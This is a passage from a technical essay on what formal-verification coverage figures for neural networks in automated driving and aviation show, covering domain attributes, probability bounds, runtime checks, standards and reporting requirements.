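A cell can count as covered because a test or recording falls inside it, because a verifier has certified one image from it, or because proofs cover every image the cell can produce. The studies by Cheng, de Gelder, Stefani and their colleagues all use the first criterion. Stefani and colleagues acknowledge that an occupied cell shows that someone exercised the region, but not that the model behaves correctly there.

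A system can pass some tests in an occupied cell and fail others. Schäfer and Cichon (2025), in *Incremental Validation of Automated Driving Functions using Generic Volumes*, divided one task of a shunting locomotive in a simulated Munich yard into four small domains, all with clear skies and midday light. They placed cubes with edges of up to 3 m on or beside the track and made 56 test runs. On one section, the locomotive stopped correctly for cubes of 0.5, 1.0 and 1.5 m but failed for cubes of 2.0, 2.5 and 3.0 m. The program that grouped the laser-scanner points into objects did not recognise the largest cubes, which were about the size of a freight wagon. A tester who tried only the 0.5 m cube, because small obstacles seem hardest to detect, would have marked the cell as covered and passed.

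More tests per cell reduce this risk slowly. If ten independent, randomly chosen tests in a cell all succeed, the function may still fail in up to 26% of the situations there, at 95% confidence.

A certified image adds a proof, but only for its immediate surroundings. The lane-keeping experiments of Ghalan and colleagues allow a direct comparison. Take the networks that they trained on all four conditions, one for each road, and treat each combination of road and condition as a cell:

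| When a cell counts as covered | Cells covered, out of eight |
|---|---|
| The car drove through it and kept its lane | 8 |
| The verifier certified the steering averaged over the sampled positions | 6, of which 2 are vacuous |
| Proofs cover every image that the cell can produce | 0 |

The two vacuous certificates are for clear conditions. A rule requiring only one certified image per cell would cover at least the same six cells as the rule in the second row, because if the average deviation is within the tolerance, the deviation at one or more positions is too. The last row is 0 because the certificates don't cover the road between the sampled positions or the views from other positions in the lane.

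None of these studies reports the third kind of coverage for a road domain divided by attributes such as weather, road type and traffic, though others in the literature may. Ghalan and colleagues prove results only at isolated positions. Cheng, de Gelder and their colleagues cover combinations of attributes but prove nothing about a network. The closest results are proofs for tiles of road position, such as those of Yang and Rinard, which cover every offset and viewing angle in one drawn scene.

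Yang and Rinard's main proof run took about 15 hours on 40 processors for a single scene. If every scene were as simple as theirs, repeating the run for one scene in each of the 45 pairwise cases would take about four weeks. Repeating it for one scene in each of the 9.8 million cells would take about 17,000 years. Even then, the proofs would not cover whole cells, because a cell such as "bend radius 250–500 m, visibility 50–200 m" contains infinitely many scenes. Combining pairwise selection with proofs over position is therefore feasible for simple scenes and would show more than a single test of each case would, but it would leave most combinations of three or more attributes without any proof.

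### Attributes that nobody listed

All of these counts assume that the list of attributes is complete. In *How Many Operational Design Domains, Objects, and Events?*, Koopman and Fratrik (2019) give a long list of factors for validating self-driving cars and state that any such list is "unlikely to be complete". The objects include funeral processions, street dining, draft animals, spilled cargo and low-flying aircraft, and the events include a civilian directing traffic, people reserving parking spaces with chairs, and an attempted carjacking. Published excerpts of both lists end with a question to readers about what is missing.

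Some of their entries do not concern the road scene. The University of York's *Defining the operating environment* reproduces their proposal for the contents of an ODD description, which include communication modes, differences between countries, and how recent the map data are. The car may steer by an outdated map, and a camera image does not show that the map is outdated.

If a domain's definition omits an attribute, the calculated coverage stays the same but the true coverage drops. Suppose the definition of the invented motorway domain omits an eleventh attribute with five values, such as the type of crash barrier, and every test took place beside the same type. Tests that cover every combination of the ten listed attributes would then cover 20% of the combinations of all eleven. Pairwise coverage would drop less, from 100% to 85%, because the tests still cover all 1,125 original pairs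 and 50 of the 250 new ones. Each further missing attribute of this kind would divide the coverage of full combinations by five again.

Whether the missing conditions belong to the domain depends on how one reads the list. Under the permissive assumption that Shakeri describes, they do, and the car may drive in conditions that nobody counted. Under the restrictive reading, anything not listed is forbidden, and the coverage figure remains correct for the smaller domain. The car must then recognise unlisted conditions and refuse to drive in them, which is difficult if nobody anticipated them. Felske and colleagues recommend a mixture in which the domain excludes unlisted attributes but includes all unmentioned varieties of a listed attribute. A domain that lists lane markings would therefore include every kind of marking.

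One way to find attributes missing from a domain description is to write scenarios and compare them with the listed attributes. In one constructed example, an autonomous tractor may work on fields anywhere in Europe as long as there is no rain, snow or hail. A scenario with a pedestrian on a snow-covered field reveals a gap, because the description excludes falling snow but not snow on the ground. The revised description excludes snow-covered and frozen soil. It also excludes people taller than two metres, because in another scenario the imagined detector might mistake them for trees. This second change makes the description more precise, but a tractor cannot keep tall people off a field. The method also removes parts of the domain for which no valid scenarios exist, which raises coverage without any new test. This is legitimate if the vehicle stays out of the excluded conditions.

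Schäfer and Cichon use cubes of different sizes instead of listing obstacles such as rabbits, people and wagons. This works for their locomotive because its obstacle detector checks only whether something occupies the track. A neural network that processes camera images may also react to colour and texture, so its response to a grey cube may not predict its response to a cow.

Another approach derives the domain from recorded data. Christensen, Köster and colleagues (2026), in *Defining Operational Conditions for Safety-Critical AI-Based Systems from Data*, argue that experts often leave the ODD incomplete and that the links between parameters are the hardest part to write down in advance. Their method surrounds each recorded situation with a bell-shaped function that is 1 at the situation and falls towards 0 with distance. It combines these functions into one score between 0 and 1, and a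 new situation belongs to the domain if its score reaches a threshold. The resulting region can follow complicated links between parameters, such as speed and visibility, that no expert stated. But the method cannot show that a parameter matters if nobody recorded it, such as the type of crash barrier.

Ryan and McDermid (2024) point out in *Will the real Operating Domain please stand up?* that a domain description depends on human understanding of what varies, and that it shapes data collection, testing and deployment. If its writers overlook a factor, the training data may not include it, and tests drawn from the same description will not reveal the problem.

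## What a coverage figure supports and what it does not

A developer might report in a safety case, the written argument that a vehicle is acceptably safe for a stated use, that certificates cover 99% of a driving domain. This figure is not a probability or the share of situations in which the car drives correctly, though readers may take it for either. The proofs do support some narrower conclusions.

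### Conclusions that follow from the proofs

A certificate proves that a property holds for every input in the certified region, including inputs that nobody has tested. It has no sampling error, but it applies only to the network that the verifier analysed. Engineers often convert a network before installing it, for example by storing its weights with fewer digits. If the conversion changes the output by at most η anywhere in the region, two outputs that differed by at most τ can now differ by up to τ + 2η. To guarantee the lane-keeping tolerance of 0.0120 after a conversion with η = 0.001, the verifier would have to prove a tolerance of 0.0100 for the original network. In the second issue of its concept paper on machine learning, the European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) asks applicants to show that conversions preserve a network's properties. It expects this to require formal methods,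 the family of mathematical techniques that includes verifiers.

Measuring coverage also produces a list of gaps, which is often more useful than the percentage. The list should separate the cells where the verifier found a counterexample, those it left undecided and those it was never run on. A counterexample calls for a change to the network or the domain, whereas an undecided cell may need only more computing time. EASA suggests using formal methods to search for inputs that make the network fail and adding them to the training data. Retraining changes the weights, however, so every earlier certificate lapses and verification has to start again.

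A third use is to compare two versions of a network. The comparison is fair only if the domain, weighting, property, verifier and time limit are the same for both. Even then, undecided cells can leave the result open. Take these invented results on 1,000 cells:

| Version | Proved | Refuted | Undecided | Share of cells where the property holds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 600 | 260 | 140 | 60% to 74% |
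| B | 650 | 330 | 20 | 65% to 67% |

Version B has the higher coverage, but the property may hold in more cells for version A. The totals also don't show which cells were proved for A but refuted for B, which an engineer would want to know before installing the update. In the 2022 draft of their standard on formal methods for neural networks, the international standards bodies ISO and IEC (2023) noted that stability, meaning how little the output changes when the input does, can be useful for comparing networks even where it is hard to say how regular the expected behaviour is.

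### From coverage to a probability

Coverage weighted by volume or by equal cells is not a probability of anything on the road, because cars do not spread their time evenly over the domain. One further assumption connects the two. Let c be the coverage under the uniform weighting, so that the uncovered part has a share of 1 − c. Suppose that no part of the domain receives more than K times the share of driving that the uniform weighting gives it. Applying this to the uncovered part gives

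P(outside the certified region) ≤ K × (1 − c)

With c = 0.99 and K = 50, the bound is 0.5, so the car could spend half its time outside a region that covers 99% of the domain. For example, suppose a domain is divided into 100 equal cells and all driving takes place in two of them, half in each. Each of those two cells then receives 50 times its uniform share. If one of them is the only cell without a proof, coverage is 99% and the car is outside the region half the time.

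A car can also spend most of its time inside the certified region when coverage is low. If one of the 100 cells holds 90% of the driving and is the only one with a proof, coverage is 1%, but the car is inside the region 90% of the time. K is at least 90 here, so the bound is at least 89, which is useless because a probability can't exceed 1. The bound can therefore show that high coverage is good enough, but it can't show that low coverage is bad.

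For equal cells, the bound is the number of uncovered cells times the largest share of driving in any one cell. If the busiest cell in the invented motorway domain of 9.8 million cells holds 1% of the driving, K is about 97,700, and the bound reaches 1 once 100 cells lack a proof, when coverage is still 99.999%. With K = 50, coverage would have to be above 99.998% for the bound to guarantee that the probability of being outside is below 0.1%.

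Developers with driving records don't need K. They can count how much recorded driving falls into uncovered cells. If none of 3,000 independent drives entered one, the probability that a new drive will is below 0.1% at 95% confidence. That figure also depends on where and when the recorded cars drove. A draft on statistical methods for neural networks (ISO/IEC, 2025) gives the example of a German speech recogniser designed for equal numbers of men and women. If 80% of its users are men, its overall performance may change even though no single input is new. K is 1.6 for this shift, provided the mix of voices within each group stays the same. A lane-keeping system that moves from a dry region to a foggy one could easily have a K in the hundreds.

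The bound limits how often the car is outside the region, so it also limits how often the proved property fails. The true rate of failure is

P(property fails) = P(outside) × P(property fails, given outside)

If the property is proven inside the certified regions, the car is outside them half the time, and tests show that the property fails in at most 1% of those outside situations, then it fails in at most 0.5% of all situations. The coverage figure shows where the tests are needed. The tests must sample the uncovered situations in proportion to how often they occur on the road.

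### Outside the region

A network may be safe outside its certified region, since the verifier may have run out of time there or never been run. On the arterial road of Ghalan and colleagues, one network kept its lane without a certificate both in fog and at night. A coverage of 55% therefore doesn't imply a failure rate of 45%, and a car that stops whenever it leaves the region might constantly make unnecessary stops.

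If a certified region contains 95% of camera frames and the vehicle's fallback is to brake on every frame outside it, a car with a 30-frame-per-second camera would brake on an average of 1.5 frames every second. The developer would have to let the car continue without braking through short excursions from the region, and would need evidence beyond the coverage figure to show that this is safe.

### Stable but wrong

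Local robustness requires only that the output stay nearly the same when the input changes slightly. A network that commands "straight ahead" for every image satisfies this for any tolerance, so stability certificates would cover 100% of any domain even though the network could not steer around a bend. ISO/IEC lists both stability and sensitivity, the extent to which the output varies when the input changes. A report on a steering network should include both, for example by adding a proof that the commands for left and right bends differ by at least a stated amount.

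Stability can also be the wrong requirement. Fog should hardly change the steering on a given bend, but it should change the speed. A speed controller certified as perfectly stable under fog would keep driving at 130 km/h when visibility drops to 50 m.

If the correct answer is the same for every image in the set, a test on the clear frame can be combined with the certificate to limit the error. When the measured steering error on that frame is at most e and the certificate limits the change to τ, the error on every image in the set is at most e + τ. For example, a measured error of 0.005 and a certified change of 0.0120 give a limit of 0.017, which is above the tolerance that the certificate was meant to ensure. Proofs such as Yang and Rinard's avoid the problem because they take the correct answer from the state of the scene.

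### A complete model of the road

A coverage percentage applies only to the domain it was measured over, so readers have to judge the choice of domain separately from the percentage. A proof over every position in a drawn scene, for example, may cover no photographs. ISO/IEC defines a domain as a set of possible inputs "characterized by attributes of the environment" and requires developers to define these attributes clearly, but a clearly defined list can still leave out an attribute.

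### Frames and drives

The lane-keeping tolerance comes from an error that lasts 1.85 seconds and pushes the car 0.668 m sideways. Drift grows with the square of time, so the same error lasting 3.7 seconds pushes the car 2.67 m, well into the next lane. The car could therefore leave its lane even if the error in every frame stayed within the tolerance. In practice, the network steers back when the car drifts, but this depends on its output for off-centre views, which a proof about centred frames doesn't cover.

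Feedback can also make a drive safer than frame-by-frame coverage implies. A single bad command lasting a thirtieth of a second hardly moves the car, and later commands can correct the error. So frame-by-frame coverage is neither an upper nor a lower limit on how safely the car drives.

Probabilities per frame don't convert directly to probabilities per drive either. If 0.1% of frames lie outside the region, an hour of driving at 30 frames per second has 108 of them on average, or 3.6 seconds. They might all occur in 0.1% of one-hour drives, or be spread out so that almost every drive has some. ISO/IEC similarly distinguishes stability tests, which treat inputs as independent, from reachability tests, which use a coherent sequence of an agent's actions. In its draft, it warns that statistical tests can miss dangerous sequences, and recommends them only where the network's output has few dimensions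 and there are enough sequences to cover the possibilities. Proofs that follow the vehicle over time, like that of Katz and colleagues for a taxiing aircraft, apply directly to the whole drive, but only for modelled images.

### Can the car tell that it is inside?

A proof is more useful on the road if the car can check whether the current frame is in the certified region. How well the car can check this depends on how the region is defined.

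To check whether a frame lies in a certified ball, the car compares it with every stored centre. With 50,000 centres and the 7,056 coordinates of the lane-keeping crop, this takes up to 353 million comparisons per frame, or about 10.6 billion per second at 30 frames a second, which a graphics processor can manage. Storing the centres for the grid of 10¹³ balls from the manifold example would take about 31 petabytes. The check is exact and needs no other sensor. However, almost no new frame would pass it, since even handwritten test digits all fell outside the balls around training digits.

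An activation pattern takes far less computation to check. The car runs the network anyway, so it only has to compare the states of a few hundred neurons with a list. The check must use the same arithmetic as the proof, because rounding can switch a neuron whose weighted input is close to zero. But if the proof is that every input following the pattern gets the label 1, passing the check adds little, because the network has already output 1. Being inside a ball around a correctly labelled image is stronger evidence that the label is right, since an image that differs imperceptibly from a picture of a 1 is almost certainly also a picture of a 1.

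For tiles of road position, the car can check whether a camera frame falls within any tile's pixel ranges. In Yang and Rinard's scene, if the frame lies in some tile, the network's estimate is within 12.66 units and 7.13 degrees of that tile's true position, so the car only needs to search about 36,000 of the 960,000 tiles. A frame that falls within a tile's ranges has a proved limit on its position error. This is the most useful guarantee of the three, but camera noise would make nearly every real frame fail the check.

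The other way to check a tile is to measure its parameters with separate instruments. The position has to come from something other than the camera network, such as satellite positioning with a detailed map, because the proof is supposed to check the network's own estimate. Sensor error also shrinks the usable region. If a proof covers visibility of 100 m or more and the sensor may be off by 20 m, the car can rely on the proof only for readings of 120 m or more. The blends of Ghalan and colleagues have a further problem, since no sensor measures their strength s, which is not a physical fog density.

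*Enhancing Uncertainty Quantification for Runtime Safety Assurance Using Causal Risk Analysis* (Bouchekir and Guzman Cancimance, 2025) describes how such measurements could work for a self-parking car. It divides fog into five classes, from visibility above 1,610 m to below 60 m, and sets similar limits for light, rain, snow and speed. While the car is operating, a Bayesian network, a model that combines probabilities along chains of cause and effect, turns the readings into a confidence score for the object detector. A program also refines the limits using simulation records.

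One of the refined rules shows why someone should review such limits. For certain combinations of light, sun angle, speed and rain, it places fog values up to 2,615 inside the operating domain and higher values outside. If the fog value is visibility in metres, as in the table of units, the rule allows the car to drive in thicker fog but not in thinner fog. Either the unit is wrong or the program learned a pattern with no physical meaning. Readings within the limits also show only that the conditions are permitted, not that the frame resembles the images in a proof. A frame taken through a muddy lens won't resemble them.

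| Region | What the car checks | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Balls | distance to every stored image | almost no new frame passes |
| Activation patterns | states of the listed neurons | passing doesn't show that the output is right |
| Tiles, by pixels | whether each pixel lies in the tile's range | noise pushes real frames out |
| Tiles, by sensors | position, visibility and so on | the image may still differ from the modelled one |

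### Whether coverage scores predict robustness

Older coverage scores for neural networks counted neurons instead of inputs. Neuron coverage is the share of neurons that at least one test input switches on, modeled on the share of program lines that a software test executes. Researchers hoped that networks whose tests covered more neurons would be more robust.

Dong, Liu and colleagues (2019), in *There is Limited Correlation between Coverage and Robustness for Deep Neural Networks*, tested whether coverage correlates with robustness in 100 networks for handwritten digits and small photographs. They trained 25 networks, attacked each with three methods, and retrained it separately on the successful attacks from each method, producing 75 more. They then computed 25 scores for each network and compared how the scores ranked the networks. One robustness score, CLEVER, estimates from samples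 the smallest input change that could alter the network's answer.

Neuron coverage had a rank correlation of between −0.16 and −0.29 with the CLEVER scores. At −0.29, about 64% of pairs of networks have opposite rankings on the two scores, if there are no ties. The correlation is weak, and in the wrong direction. Retraining on tests that raised coverage did not reliably raise robustness either. Dong and colleagues suggest that these scores are too easy to max out, because a few inputs can switch on most of the neurons. Their results varied with the type of network, and CLEVER is itself only an estimate. (ISO/IEC recommends using an estimator of this kind only to compare networks, not as an absolute measure.)

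Scores based on certificates are more directly linked to robustness, because each success is a proof about changed inputs. But there is little evidence that they predict how a network drives. It consists mainly of the six arterial cases of Ghalan and colleagues, of which certification matched four. The certified share varies widely between Le and Cao's networks, which suggests that it measures something accuracy misses. Studies have yet to show, on a large number of driving networks, that a higher certified share means fewer failures on the road.

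### What the standards and regulators ask for

The two documents that cover road vehicles most directly are ISO/PAS 8800:2024, on the safety of AI components, and ISO 21448:2022, on hazards that arise even though nothing is broken, such as a camera network misreading a scene. ISO 21448 defines the operational design domain with a shorter version of SAE's definition, judging by the draft that Bouchekir and Guzman Cancimance quote. It sorts scenarios by whether they are hazardous and whether the developers know about them, and developers work to shrink the hazardous groups until the remaining risk is acceptable. Assessing that risk requires knowing how often situations occur, so a certified share of equal cells is not enough without something like the K bound.

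In its 2023 standard on using formal methods to assess robustness, ISO/IEC states that local guarantees, which concern a single test sample, "do not extend to other samples in the dataset". Global guarantees are possible where each input has a meaning of its own, as in aircraft collision avoidance, but are harder to specify for inputs such as pixels. A more optimistic proposal on the website of BSI, the British standards body, recommends formal methods for properties "proven true on whole domains and not just isolated inputs". Both descriptions are accurate, but most proofs on camera images are local.

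The 2025 ISO/IEC draft on statistical tests requires developers to cover the domain of use "as much as possible", without giving a number, and to set thresholds before the assessment. They may split the domain into regions but must justify the split, so that it does not skew the result. They must also test meaningful combinations of disturbances. Once the system is in use, they must regularly collect new data and check that the domain of actual use still matches the one they validated. The draft describes formal proofs as sound but possibly incomplete, and statistical tests as unsound but able to explore the whole input space, which is a good reason to use both.

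Aviation guidance is more specific about coverage. EASA asks applicants to:

- confirm that the test data cover the whole operational design domain "with the necessary level of completeness and representativeness"
- verify the stability of the trained network across the whole domain, including edge and corner cases
- evaluate the network's performance on all pairs of domain parameters

None of these requires a proof for every cell. The guidance describes stability checks as verification cases for disturbances such as sensor noise, and ordinary tests can supply those cases. EASA calls formal methods promising for robustness but says that, "in the current state of research", they are limited to local evaluations. Stefani and colleagues ask for a data point in every relevant cell, but they point out that EASA does not define the necessary level of completeness.

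In 2023, EASA and the aerospace company Collins published the results of *IPC Project ForMuLA*, their joint project on formal methods. According to slides by Cofer (2023), the project proposed formal methods as a way to meet several of EASA's objectives and demonstrated them on a system that estimates the remaining useful life of equipment. The project's completeness check divides the domain into subspaces and tests whether each contains enough examples. Stefani and colleagues object that the project demonstrated this check on only two categorical parameters, judged the result by eye, and didn't specify how fine the subspaces should be. A further study for EASA, on representative data, generalisation and robustness, is meant to support the agency's rulemaking. The joint industry standard ED-324 / ARP6983 was still in development in 2026, according to Kirov in *Assurance of Machine Learning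 in Aviation*, so the aviation requirements may still change.

### Whether the figure belongs in a safety case

The best argument for including coverage figures is that a proof covers inputs that no test will sample. Stefani and colleagues cite Voas's software-testing model, which explains this advantage. In that model, a test reveals a fault only if it executes the faulty part, the fault corrupts the program's internal state, and the corruption reaches the output. A test that lands in a cell guarantees only the first step, whereas a proof over the entire cell rules out every violation of the stated property there. To compute coverage, developers must also define the whole domain, and the uncovered parts show where to test next.

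There are also good arguments against it. Valentin argues that proofs take too many resources for the little they cover. Equal weighting can direct effort to situations that almost never occur, as Stefani and colleagues acknowledge. They describe a rival approach, by Cotroneo and colleagues, that samples tests according to how often each kind of input occurs in operation. A developer can also raise the figure by redefining the domain or choosing a property that is easy to prove. A number close to 100% is likely to mislead readers who do not look up the denominator.

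A coverage figure should be used in a safety case only as evidence for a narrow claim, such as "the position error stays below 25 cm for every generated image in these cells". Showing that the vehicle is safe requires exposure data, tests of the uncovered part and an argument about the whole drive. Whether the narrow claim is worth the computing time depends mostly on whether the car can recognise in service that it is inside the certified region. It can do this for functions with a few measured inputs, but for camera networks the existing checks either reject nearly every frame or accept frames without showing that the output is right.

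### What a report should state

A reader needs the following information to interpret a coverage figure:

- the exact network, including its weights and the arithmetic it uses in the car
- the property and tolerance, and whether the proof concerns stability or correctness
- the domain, with the attributes and their ranges, and any combinations the developers removed as impossible
- the weighting of its parts, and which of the three meanings of a covered cell applies
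- the verifier and its time limit, with separate counts for proved, refuted and undecided cases
- the source of the images and their measured distance from recorded ones
- the share of driving inside the region, or a justified value of K
- how the car checks that it is inside, and the share of new frames that pass

For balls, the report should also state the share covered by their union. Stefani and colleagues mention that methods based on balls around samples can give a coverage above 100%. This happens if the volumes are added up without subtracting the overlaps. On a line from 0 to 1, balls of radius 0.3 around 0.4 and 0.6 have a total length of 1.2 but together cover only 0.8.

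Serrano and colleagues proved 55% of the cells in their first experiment, and they report several of these items: the domain and its cells, the tolerance, separate counts of proved, refuted and undecided cells, and a similarity score between the decoder's images and the simulator's. To complete the report, someone would have to measure how often a car occupies each cell, how far real camera frames lie from the decoder's images, and what share of those frames a check in the car would accept. Without these measurements, "55% coverage" describes the decoder's images of an empty road and does not give a car's failure rate.
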